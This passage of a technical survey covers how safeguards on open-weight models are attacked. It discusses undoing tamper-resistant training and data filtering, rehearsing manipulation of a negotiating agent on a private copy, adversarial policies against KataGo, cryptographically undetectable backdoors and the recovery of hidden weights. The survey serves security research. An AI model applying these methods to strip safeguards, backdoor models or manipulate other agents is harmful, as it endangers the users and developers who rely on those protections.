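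The paper then proves that an informed attacker can undo this. The simplest way is to merge each enlarged layer with the one that cancels it, which is like turning (10, 0.1) back into (1, 1). A more general result covers the case where the developer disguises the extra layers. Let M be the largest factor by which any of the network's n layers can stretch its input. By adding at most (k − 1)·n layers, the attacker can rewrite the network so that the largest factor is only the k-th root of M. If M is one million and k = 6, the new factor is 10. The new model is up to six times as deep and takes more compute to train, but it is trainable again. If the developer multiplies M by another thousand, the attacker can keep the factor at 10 by raising k from 6 to 9.

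Rosati and colleagues' theorem applies to defences that slow training down, and it assumes a fairly standard network. Under that assumption, large stretch factors are the only way to make training arbitrarily slow without changing what the model does. Stopping attackers from rewriting the network at all would be a problem for program obfuscation.

The same team retested earlier defences while varying the attacker's training speed, and found that all of them failed. At the attacker's best setting, a model with TAR scored above 60% on the biology test after about 66 training steps.

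### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed the dangerous material before training began. A program searched every document in the training data and flagged those with two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then decided which flagged documents to drop. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

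The team trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with the same design and the same amount of text, so that the filtering was the main difference between them. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer to a biology question without seeing the others, they did about as well as chance. They showed no measurable loss of general ability.

The filtered models also resisted tampering for much longer than earlier models. They still showed substantial resistance after the team fine-tuned them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the competing defences in the study withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a competing defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not give the filtered models any of the missing biology. However,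 the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined attacker could easily train for longer.

Filtering does not help if the attacker supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues had the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the tested models a passage containing the answer to each. Filtered models could use these passages well. Adding circuit breaking mostly prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can find the right passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. This is a fair point about looking up single facts, but it is weaker for a capable model that can combine many sources into a plan.

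A model can also lack knowledge of a subject without being slow to learn it. Li and colleagues took a model that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors and used existing unlearning methods to suppress any answers about them. They then trained it on a separate set of facts about the same authors. With one method, a score for how much of the new material the model could reproduce rose from 0.032 to 0.257.

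Their alternative pushes selected neurons far into the range where ReLU and similar functions are flat, so that almost no gradient passes through them. It resisted training better than the unlearning methods did. But in a preliminary experiment, freezing the 10% of internal channels most involved in learning the new facts reduced the learning by only 24%, which suggests that learning can take many routes.

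In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues proved that removing information cannot by itself guarantee resistance. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero when it reveals nothing. A small example similar to their construction shows that even when a model's outputs contain zero information about the harmful task, this guarantees no useful minimum on the number of steps an attacker needs.

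Let the input x be 1 or −1, let the correct answer equal x, and let the model output w·x. A developer who erases the skill by setting w to 0 gets a model that always outputs 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The average loss is ½(w − 1)², so a single training step of size 1 moves w from 0 to 1 and restores the skill completely. Any guarantee based only on the output containing no information about the answer must also hold for this model, so it can't ensure that retraining takes more than one step. The skill comes back quickly because the model still receives x in a convenient form. In a large model, features learned from harmless text can play the same role as x.

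The team also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models with a short attack of 293 steps, this time training on questions from the biology test. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the questions it was trained on, compared with 58.5% for the filtered one. The team then rescaled some of the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, much as replacing (1, 1) with (10, 0.1) leaves the product unchanged. After this rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. The opposite rescaling slowed the unfiltered model, which took 225 steps to reach 60%, compared with 150 for the filtered model in its original form.

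Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account, but their results do not fully support this. On questions kept out of the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. The six-point gap is only slightly larger than the spread between the three runs of each attack, but it still favours filtering. The attack was also far shorter than the original one and used different material, so it does not show how well the rescaled model would resist 10,000 steps of training on biology papers. Filtering still has the best experimental record of the defences described here, but no proof sets a minimum on the effort needed to undo it.

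### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used a related method on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in its own apps and API in October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the open release would not advance what freely available models can do. On the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

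The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3. One likely reason is that finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Dangerous biology is easier to separate from the rest of a model's training.

The stage at which training material is removed also matters. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Removing material from that stage cannot erase what the base had already learned, so it is a much milder measure than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

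All of these scores describe the model as released. Its tamper resistance is a separate measurement of how much training it takes to restore the missing 9.5 percentage points. That amount may not matter much to an attacker, because DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7% on the same test.

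## Predicting what a model will do by running a copy

Someone who downloads a model can also run it unchanged to predict how other people's copies will behave. Suppose a retailer uses an open-weight model to negotiate purchases by email, and a supplier downloads the same model. If the supplier considers four possible messages in each of five rounds, there are 4^5, or 1,024, possible lines of negotiation.

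On a private copy, the supplier can save the conversation after any round, then return to that point and try a different message. Exploring every line takes 1,364 replies (4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024), and the retailer sees none of them. The supplier then chooses the line that ended with the highest price and sends its five emails to the real agent. Without a copy, the supplier would have to restart the negotiation for every line and send the real agent 5,120 emails, which the retailer would surely notice.

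### What the copy has to match

The rehearsal predicts the real negotiation exactly only if the copy computes the same thing from the same inputs. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, treat a model's reply as a function of the prompt, the weights, the random seed, the hardware and software, and the other requests on the server at that moment. For an agent that uses tools, this becomes roughly:

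reply = F(weights, context, tool results, seed, arithmetic)

The copy has to use the same version of the weights as the model being predicted. A retailer that has fine-tuned the model is running a different version, and commercial services sometimes change a model without telling customers, as *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes.

The context includes any hidden instructions. If the retailer has told its agent never to pay more than $40 a unit, a copy without that instruction may agree to $50. The supplier can guess several versions of the instructions and look for a message that works with all of them. The context also includes tool results, and an agent that checks its stock and finds the warehouse full will negotiate differently.

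The seed controls the random choice of tokens. Many serving programs add a random number to each token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. Suppose "accept" has a logit of 2.0 and "decline" has 1.0. If the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.6, the totals are 2.3 and 2.6, and the model writes "decline". A setting called temperature multiplies the random numbers, so a higher temperature gives more varied replies. The program generates the random numbers from the seed, so anyone who has the seed can generate them again.

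In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used a copy of a model to check whether a provider had run the model it promised. With the same seed, the copy chose the same token as the provider's model over 98% of the time. Prediction is harder than checking, because a checker can see the provider's text up to each token, while a predictor has only the copy's own text, which can diverge after one mismatch. If each token matched independently with probability 0.98, a reply of 100 tokens would match completely only about 13% of the time.

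### When the seed is secret

A provider can draw a new seed for every request and keep it secret. The seed is the closest thing a released model has to a cryptographic key, since it is short and easy to hide or replace. But it protects much less than a key does, because anyone with the weights can calculate how likely a given reply is. A reply with probability 0.99 will appear about 99 times in 100, even if the seeds are secret.

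The attacker can calculate the probability of a reply with a fixed wording by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, the whole reply has a probability of 0.90. An attacker who saw only text would need about 900 trials to estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point. When many wordings would express the same decision, the attacker can estimate the decision's probability from private trials, as with a jailbreak.

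An attacker who knows that a reply has probability 0.9 can rely on it for one step, but a long plan that depends on many such replies will usually fail. If each of 20 steps independently goes as expected with probability 0.9, the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. This rises to 0.82 at 0.99 per step and 0.90 at 0.995. The attacker therefore has good reason to use the copy to search for messages that make the next reply almost certain.

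Preparing for unexpected replies also helps the attacker. If they can recover from half of them, each step succeeds with probability 0.95, and the 20-step chain succeeds with probability 0.36. An attacker who can run the copy during the real conversation doesn't need a 20-step prediction, because they can replan after each reply.

A model's actions also vary less than its words. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), almost every run of the older model GPT-4o mini at temperature 0.7 produced a new text. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran agents five times on each of 20 questions at the same temperature and counted the different sequences of actions they took. The average per question was 1.6 for GPT-5, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. The tasks were short, and longer ones would give the runs more chances to diverge.

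### Why replies vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the random numbers have no effect. The same weights can still give different replies, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

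Servers process requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Customers can't see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

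Such changes happen only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices made alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed 62 times, always where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. But one changed token can affect every token after it. In a separate test on maths problems, with coarser rounding, 53.8% of answers differed somewhere.

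Most of these differences probably don't matter to an attacker. When Xin and colleagues varied only the load on a server, the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%. The two studies used different models, but the gap between their results suggests that a model's wording changes much more easily than its final answer.

The variation is also less random than it looks. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports bit-identical results when the chip model, software, number format, batch size and division of work between chips were fixed. The only exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so a predictor may not need the same hardware.

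An attacker who knows the rest of the setup can therefore run the copy at several batch sizes and see whether the reply changes. The attacker may have few distinct cases to try, since Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64. Not knowing the software is a bigger obstacle. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports that changing only the program that computes attention altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

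Developers are now removing this variation for reasons such as easier debugging and more stable training. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the deterministic modes of two popular serving programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, while the team's own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar design with minimal slowdown. As these methods spread, a secret seed and secret context will be the main things that stop someone with the weights from predicting replies exactly.

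### Rehearsing against KataGo

The clearest demonstration of an attack by rehearsal comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human.

The researchers restricted themselves to gray-box access. Anyone can download KataGo's weights, but the researchers only ran the network on positions they chose and used its outputs, without reading the weights or calculating gradients from them. For each position, the network gives a probability for every possible next move and an estimate of who will win. In normal play, KataGo combines these outputs with a search that examines many continuations before choosing a move.

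A Go program usually predicts its opponent's moves by assuming that the opponent plays as it does. Wang and colleagues changed the search so that their program uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The program considers a move, passes the resulting position to the network, and draws KataGo's reply from the probabilities the network returns. It continues alternating moves in this way until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, then estimates its chance of winning from there. It repeats this process up to 600 times before choosing a move. The program learned by playing many games in this way against a frozen copy of KataGo.

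Training the first attacking program took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and the program won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the team forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

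They repeated the training against this version, using 14% of KataGo's training compute, and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million. Human amateurs can easily beat the attacker, so it wins only by exploiting KataGo's mistakes.

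The predictions didn't have to be exact. The attacker's search assumed that KataGo would choose moves directly from its network, without searching, although the real KataGo did search. A version that simulated KataGo's search took far more computation and did no better in the range tested, up to 128 positions per move. The attacker did much worse when it played a different program from the one it was predicting. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

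But a person can reuse a strategy found with the copy. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a 2023 version, but after more training against the defended program, it was winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later tested this defence and two others: nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a new KataGo-style program built on a transformer, the type of network used in most language models.

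| Defence | Positions the victim examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Training on ring positions, 2023 version | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
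| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The newly trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's training compute, and the attacker from the last round used 26%. The defences made the victim harder to beat, especially when it searched deeply. But like many defences against tampering, they all failed against an attacker trained after the defender had finished training. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could keep updating while attackers are still learning, which a company can do only for a model on its own servers.

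Go is unusually well suited to this kind of attack because both players see the whole board and KataGo has no hidden instructions. A negotiating agent with a secret price limit would be harder to predict by running a copy.

### One input and every input

People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Someone with a copy of a model can easily find out what it does with one chosen input, but may be unable to find out what it does with all possible inputs. This limit matters little to an attacker who chooses what to send, but much more to a company that has to decide whether to trust a model someone else trained.

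In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a contractor to train a loan-approval model. The contractor plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which makes it possible to reverse the model's decision on any application by changing the application slightly. The paper defines undetectability with a security game much like the one for AES, in which a tester receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to guess which. The game has a black-box and a white-box version.

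The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The contractor treats each application as a message m followed by some unimportant digits z, such as the last digits of the loan amount. The model computes its normal answer, checks whether z is a valid signature of m, and reverses the answer if it is. An honest applicant will almost never submit a valid signature by chance.

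This backdoor is undetectable from queries if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on that assumption. Even with the weights, the tester has no efficient way to find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, because the model contains only the public key. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

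A tester who reads the weights may still notice a signature checker in the model, which a loan model has no legitimate use for. The bank could then reject the model without finding a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the checker in this construction.

Their second construction is undetectable even from the weights, but only for a much simpler kind of model. The honest method draws a set of random vectors gᵢ and random offsets bᵢ, and never changes them. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

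answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

The contractor draws the vectors from a slightly different distribution, in which the product of each gᵢ with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input therefore shifts the angle of every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. Suppose there are two cosines, with output weights 2 and −1 and angles of 0.1 and 0.2 of a turn. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.809 − 0.309 = 1.309. After the contractor adds k, the sum is about −1.309, which changes a refusal to an approval or an approval to a refusal.

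The contractor follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who has the weights, the data and those random numbers can't efficiently detect the tampering, assuming certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on related problems. This backdoor is easier to steal than the first one, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k.

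The second result does not show that a trained language model can hide a backdoor from someone with its weights. The proof needs the random vectors to stay exactly as the contractor drew them. A language model also starts from random weights, but training changes all its layers many times. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive this kind of training. A proof for language models would also need a precise description of honestly trained weights. For the simple model, this is a standard bell-curve distribution, but nobody has a comparable formula for a language model.

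*Spoofing Generalization* (Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, 2022) gives a different result that needs no cryptographic assumption. A model builder with more computing power than the tester can produce a model that is right on all its training examples, but the tester can't reliably tell from its code whether it is almost always right on other inputs or no better than a coin toss. The result applies when the tester can't get new examples, since a few would show which is true.

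Recognising a trigger when it arrives can be easier than finding it in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The attacker must use a randomly chosen trigger, and the backdoored model must agree with the original almost everywhere else. The defender can learn the model's usual behaviour from random examples, predict its answer to the suspicious input and compare that prediction with the model's actual answer. This works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples, but not for programs in general if a sufficiently strong obfuscator exists.

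## Attempts to publish a working program while hiding its secret

The contractor who backdoored the bank's loan model had to hide a secret in a program that the bank could read. Makers of streaming and payment apps have a similar problem, because their apps contain cryptographic keys and run on customers' phones. White-box cryptography is the study of how to hide those keys. Its record of more than twenty years is the best evidence available on whether a developer could publish a working model and keep the weights secret.

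### Hiding a key in tables

Chow and colleagues proposed the first designs in 2002, for AES and the older cipher DES. They replaced each cipher's calculations with lookup tables, which list the output for every possible input, and built the key into the tables.

A toy cipher works on the numbers 0 to 3. It combines the input with the key by exclusive-or, then applies a public S-box that turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 2, 0, 3, 1. With a key of 1, a single table combining both steps turns inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 2, 1, 3. An attacker can work out the key from the first entry. Input 0 gives 0, and the S-box gives 0 only when it receives 1, so the key must be 1.

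The designer therefore scrambles the table's outputs with a secret random shuffle, called an encoding, and builds the reverse shuffle into the next table. If the encoding turns 0, 1, 2, 3 into 3, 0, 1, 2, the published table becomes 3, 1, 0, 2. Nobody can learn anything about the key from that table alone, because every possible key has an encoding that would produce the same table. For example, a key of 2 would give 3, 1, 2, 0 before encoding, and an encoding that swaps 0 and 2 would turn this into 3, 1, 0, 2.

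Table size is a problem for a real cipher such as AES, which needs many tables that combine two encoded bytes, each with an entry for every one of 65,536 pairs. Chow and colleagues therefore split each byte into two separately encoded 4-bit halves, which cuts each table to 256 entries, and added linear mixing steps to make up for some of the lost scrambling.

Each table hides the key, but the tables have to fit together, and an attacker can study several at once. The BGE attack of 2004, named after its inventors' initials, used this to extract the AES key in about 2^30 (a billion) steps. Later improvements cut that to 2^22 (about four million). *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers broke one later redesign in 2010 and another in 2012, and showed in 2013 that a third was equivalent to the original broken design.

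### Power analysis without a power meter

These attacks required knowing how the designer had arranged the tables. Companies that sold white-box software therefore kept their designs secret, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, and attackers had to spend a long time reverse-engineering each program first.

In 2016 Joppe Bos and three colleagues introduced differential computation analysis (DCA), an attack that requires no knowledge of the program's design. It applies the statistics of power analysis to a recording of the program's memory use. The recording has no noise and shows every bit separately, whereas a smart card's power use gives only a noisy total.

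The attacker runs the program on random inputs and records the bytes it reads or writes. For each of the 256 possible values of a key byte, the attacker predicts one bit of the S-box's output for every input, sorts the recordings into two piles, predicted 0 and predicted 1, and compares the piles' averages at every point in time. If the guess is right, the averages differ where the program handles that bit; otherwise the sorting is close to random and the averages nearly match. On one public AES challenge without encodings, 100 recordings gave the maximum difference of 1 for the right guess, while the difference for one wrong guess never exceeded 0.3.

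The encodings should have hidden this difference, but 4-bit encodings are too small to do so reliably. Of the 16 values that a 4-bit encoding shuffles, eight have a 1 in the bit that the attacker is predicting. If m of those eight also have a 1 in a particular bit after encoding, the two averages differ by

|2m − 8| / 8

which can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A random encoding gives exactly 0 about 38% of the time, and the attacker can try four encoded bits for each predicted one. Usually at least one of them gives the key away. Linear mixing makes the difference harder to find, but Alpirez Bock and colleagues generalised the attack to deal with that too.

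A DES challenge posted in 2007 went unsolved for five years. With DCA, recovering its key took 65 recordings and less than an hour, including the time to download the program. An attacker who holds a program can simulate any measurement of it, so a perfect white-box program would have to resist every side-channel attack, including those not yet invented.

### The WhibOx contests

Published designs had all failed by then, but companies could reply that their secret ones were better. The WhibOx contest (2019) is a way to test that claim, according to its organisers. Designers submit a program with a hidden key and need not explain how the program works, and anyone may download it and try to extract the key. The first two contests used AES, and the next two used ECDSA, a method for signing messages that is common in payment systems and cryptocurrency.

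| Contest | Task | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | Attackers broke all of them, 86% in under a day; the best lasted 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | Three outlasted the contest, then fell 51 days after publication |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | None lasted more than 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Attackers broke all of them; the best lasted almost five days |

In *Defeating State-of-the-Art White-Box Countermeasures with Advanced Gray-Box Attacks* (2020), Goubin, Rivain and Wang report breaking the three winning programs of 2019 with improved side-channel methods.

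Signatures turned out to be even harder to protect than AES. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. Leaving out the modular arithmetic that the real method uses,

s = (e + r·d) / k

where e is a digest of the message, d is the secret key and k is a number that must be unpredictable and different for every message. Suppose d is 5 and the program signs e = 6 with k = 2 and r = 4, which gives s = 13. The attacker runs it again on the same message but interferes with the calculation so that r becomes 8, and s comes out as 23. The change in s divided by the change in r is 10/4 = 2.5, which equals d/k. Since s = e/k + r·(d/k), the attacker has 13 = 6/k + 10, so k is 2 and d is 5.

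The attack works because k is the same in both runs. An ordinary signing program draws a new random k each time, but the owner of a white-box program can switch off any outside source of randomness, so the program has to calculate k from the message. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, broke 75% of the 2021 entries by interfering with r. In 60% of the entries, they also found two different messages with the same k, which is enough to reveal the key without interference.

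This record is partly due to weak entries. Barbu and colleagues note that 30 of the 97 programs handled the key or k without any disguise, though interference still broke 69% of the other 67. The contests also capped each program's size and running time, while a commercial product can add further layers of protection and check in with a server. But the rules gave designers an important advantage, because attackers did not know the designs. The team that built the two best entries of 2021 says that both are easy to break for someone who knows how they were designed. The scoreboards of the WhibOx contest (2024) show that a single team broke 46 of that year's 47 programs, and the points suggest that the two leading teams of designers broke each other's best work.

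The situation has not improved much since. Charlès and Udovenko report in *S5* (2025) that a 2024 attack broke the last viable masking scheme, a type of scheme that splits each sensitive value into random-looking pieces. In *Haystack ciphers* (2025), they define a minimal form of security against automated attacks and call it plausibly feasible with existing tools, though no design clearly achieves it yet. Achieving it would be a first step, well short of keeping a key safe from everything that someone holding the program could try.

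### What a model's developer would want to hide

Extracting the key is one of several ways to defeat a white-box program. Researchers distinguish five goals, and each has at least a rough counterpart for AI models.

| Goal | For a cipher | For a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Unbreakability | Nobody can extract the key | Nobody can recover the original weights |
| One-wayness | A program that encrypts does not help anyone decrypt | The model does not help anyone work backwards from a chosen output to an input |
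| Code-lifting security | Nobody can copy the whole program and use it elsewhere | The model runs only where its developer allows |
| Incompressibility | Nobody can make the program much smaller | Nobody can turn the model into a smaller or faster one |
| Traceability | A leaked copy identifies the customer who leaked it | The same, through a mark hidden in the weights |

A published cipher program must first be unbreakable, meaning that nobody can extract its key, because anyone with the key can write a new program that does everything the old one did. But hiding the key is not sufficient. In a 2013 challenge, several contestants turned an encryption program into a decryption program without finding the key.

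For a model, code lifting is a more serious problem than extraction. Someone who copies a whole disguised model can use all its skills, whether or not they can recover the original weights. Cipher designers respond with external encodings, which make the program accept only scrambled inputs or return only scrambled outputs, so it is useless without a server or another program that handles the scrambling. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a simpler measure for models, a file format that encrypts the weights and fetches the key from a server for authorised users. A stolen file is useless without the key. But an authorised user's machine has to decrypt the weights to run them, and that user can copy them from memory unless special hardware prevents it.

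Most people don't want a model to be incompressible, since developers and users routinely shrink models to save money. Distillation is also a form of compression, and anyone with a released model can generate unlimited free answers to distil it.

None of the five goals rules out modification, although some researchers have used white-box techniques to make programs resist tampering. Even if a model met the first goal and its original weights stayed hidden, users could fine-tune the disguised version until it stopped refusing requests.

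### TaylorMLP

A weight-release scheme lets a developer publish a transformed model that users can run while the original weights stay hidden. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a prominent one, TaylorMLP, so that customers could try a model on private data without sending the data to the developer. The released version is deliberately slow, so that anyone who wants to use it at scale has to ask for the original weights.

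The scheme protects part of a language model's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each neuron in an MLP layer receives a weighted sum z, adds an offset b, applies a smooth function f and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight w:

contribution = w·f(z + b)

TaylorMLP replaces this formula with a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a smooth function around a chosen point z₀:

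w·f(z + b) ≈ Θ₀ + Θ₁·(z − z₀) + Θ₂·(z − z₀)² + …

The developer publishes z₀ and the coefficients Θ but withholds w and b. With terms up to the eighth power, the three models that Wang and colleagues tested kept nearly all their accuracy but took 3.9 to 10.5 times as long to produce each token.

They called the conversion irreversible and tested this by trying to relearn the hidden weights by training on data. The reconstructed Mistral 7B averaged 7.8% on four standard tests, compared with 46.1% for the original. But an attacker has no reason to relearn the weights from data when the developer has published several numbers calculated from each one.

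Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, attacked those numbers directly. Apart from a constant that can enter Θ₀, the coefficients follow the rule

Θₙ = w·f⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative of f. The first derivative, f′, is the slope of f, and the second, f″, is the rate at which the slope changes. Since every coefficient contains the same w, dividing one by another removes it:

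2·Θ₂ / Θ₁ = f″(z₀ + b) / f′(z₀ + b)

The left side is public, and the only unknown on the right is b.

Suppose f is SiLU, a common choice defined by f(u) = u/(1 + e^(−u)), and the hidden values are w = 2 and b = −0.8. The developer chooses z₀ = 0.3 and publishes Θ₁ = 0.5201 and Θ₂ = 0.4412. The attacker computes 2 × 0.4412/0.5201 = 1.70 and looks for the u where f″(u)/f′(u) equals this. The ratio is 1.51 at u = −0.4, 1.70 at −0.5 and 1.92 at −0.6, so z₀ + b must be −0.5, and b is −0.8. The slope of SiLU at −0.5 is 0.2600, so w is 0.5201/0.2600 = 2.

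Some ratios fit two values of u, but the attacker can usually tell which is correct by checking another coefficient. A series up to the eighth power has nine coefficients for every hidden weight, so there are plenty to check. The neuron's offset is the same for all its outgoing weights, so once the attacker knows it, finding each further weight takes one division.

Yang and colleagues ran the attack on six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights and recovered 99.76% to 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. The few failures came from rounding errors. Attacking the largest model took under ten minutes on an ordinary 20-core machine without a graphics processor, and no attack cost more than $0.22 in computing.

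Wang and colleagues also said that the scheme prevents LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, because LoRA requires the original weights. This is doubtful even without the attack. The scheme leaves the attention layers unchanged, and a user can calculate gradients through a sum of powers as easily as through SiLU, so someone could probably fine-tune the slow version.

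### Three games for released weights

TaylorMLP had no precise definition of security to test it against, so Yang and colleagues wrote three, each as a game. In all three, the developer trains a model with weights W and publishes a transformed version W′. The scheme must also be correct, meaning that W′ gives the same outputs as W to within a small tolerance.

In the weight-recovery game, the attacker receives W′ and wins by producing numbers close to W. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that security in this game is a weak guarantee. For example, suppose a developer shuffles the neurons in each layer without changing what the model computes, and publishes the result. The attacker almost always loses because they cannot tell what order the neurons had before, yet the published file is a complete, fast, ordinary model that anyone can run, read and fine-tune. Judging a cipher only by whether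 anyone can find its key is the same mistake, because an attacker may be able to read messages without the key.

The efficient-inference game suits schemes like TaylorMLP that slow the model down. The attacker receives W′ and an input, and wins by producing the right output with less computation than W′ needs. Yang and colleagues prove that a scheme secure in this game is also secure against weight recovery, since an attacker who recovered the weights could run the faster original model.

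The proof assumes that recovering the weights and running the original once together take much less time than running the slow version once. TaylorMLP does not fit that assumption for short outputs. Recovering the weights of Llama 2 7B took 319 seconds, while the slow version of the similar Llama 3 8B takes only about 0.29 seconds longer per token than the original. The attack would save time overall after roughly 1,100 tokens, although the two figures come from different machines. A real attacker would willingly spend that time, so a better definition would count the total time over many inputs.

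The third game, indistinguishability, is meant to ensure that a release leaks nothing about the original weights. The attacker receives two different sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, trained on the same data, together with W′, which the developer made from one of them. The attacker wins by working out which one. Security in this game also implies security against weight recovery, because an attacker who could recover the original weights could identify them by comparing them with W₀ and W₁.

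No useful scheme can be secure in this game, however. The attacker can look for an input on which W₀ and W₁ disagree, then run all three models on it. Two training runs with different random starting points produce models that disagree slightly almost everywhere. Suppose that, for some prompt, W₀ gives a particular next token a probability of 0.62 and W₁ gives it 0.48. If W′ gives it 0.62, the developer made W′ from W₀. Correctness guarantees that this works however the developer hid the weights.

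The definition could avoid this problem only by becoming meaningless. Its tolerance could be so loose that W₀ and W₁ count as giving the same outputs, but then W′ need not behave much like its original. Or it could limit the attacker to too little computing power to run a model, even though every legitimate user can run one. Yang and colleagues are right that TaylorMLP fails the indistinguishability test, but any scheme that worked would also fail it.

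The game is modelled on a standard one for encryption, in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one and has to say which message was encrypted. That game is fair because nobody can use an encrypted message without the key, but a released model has to work for everybody.

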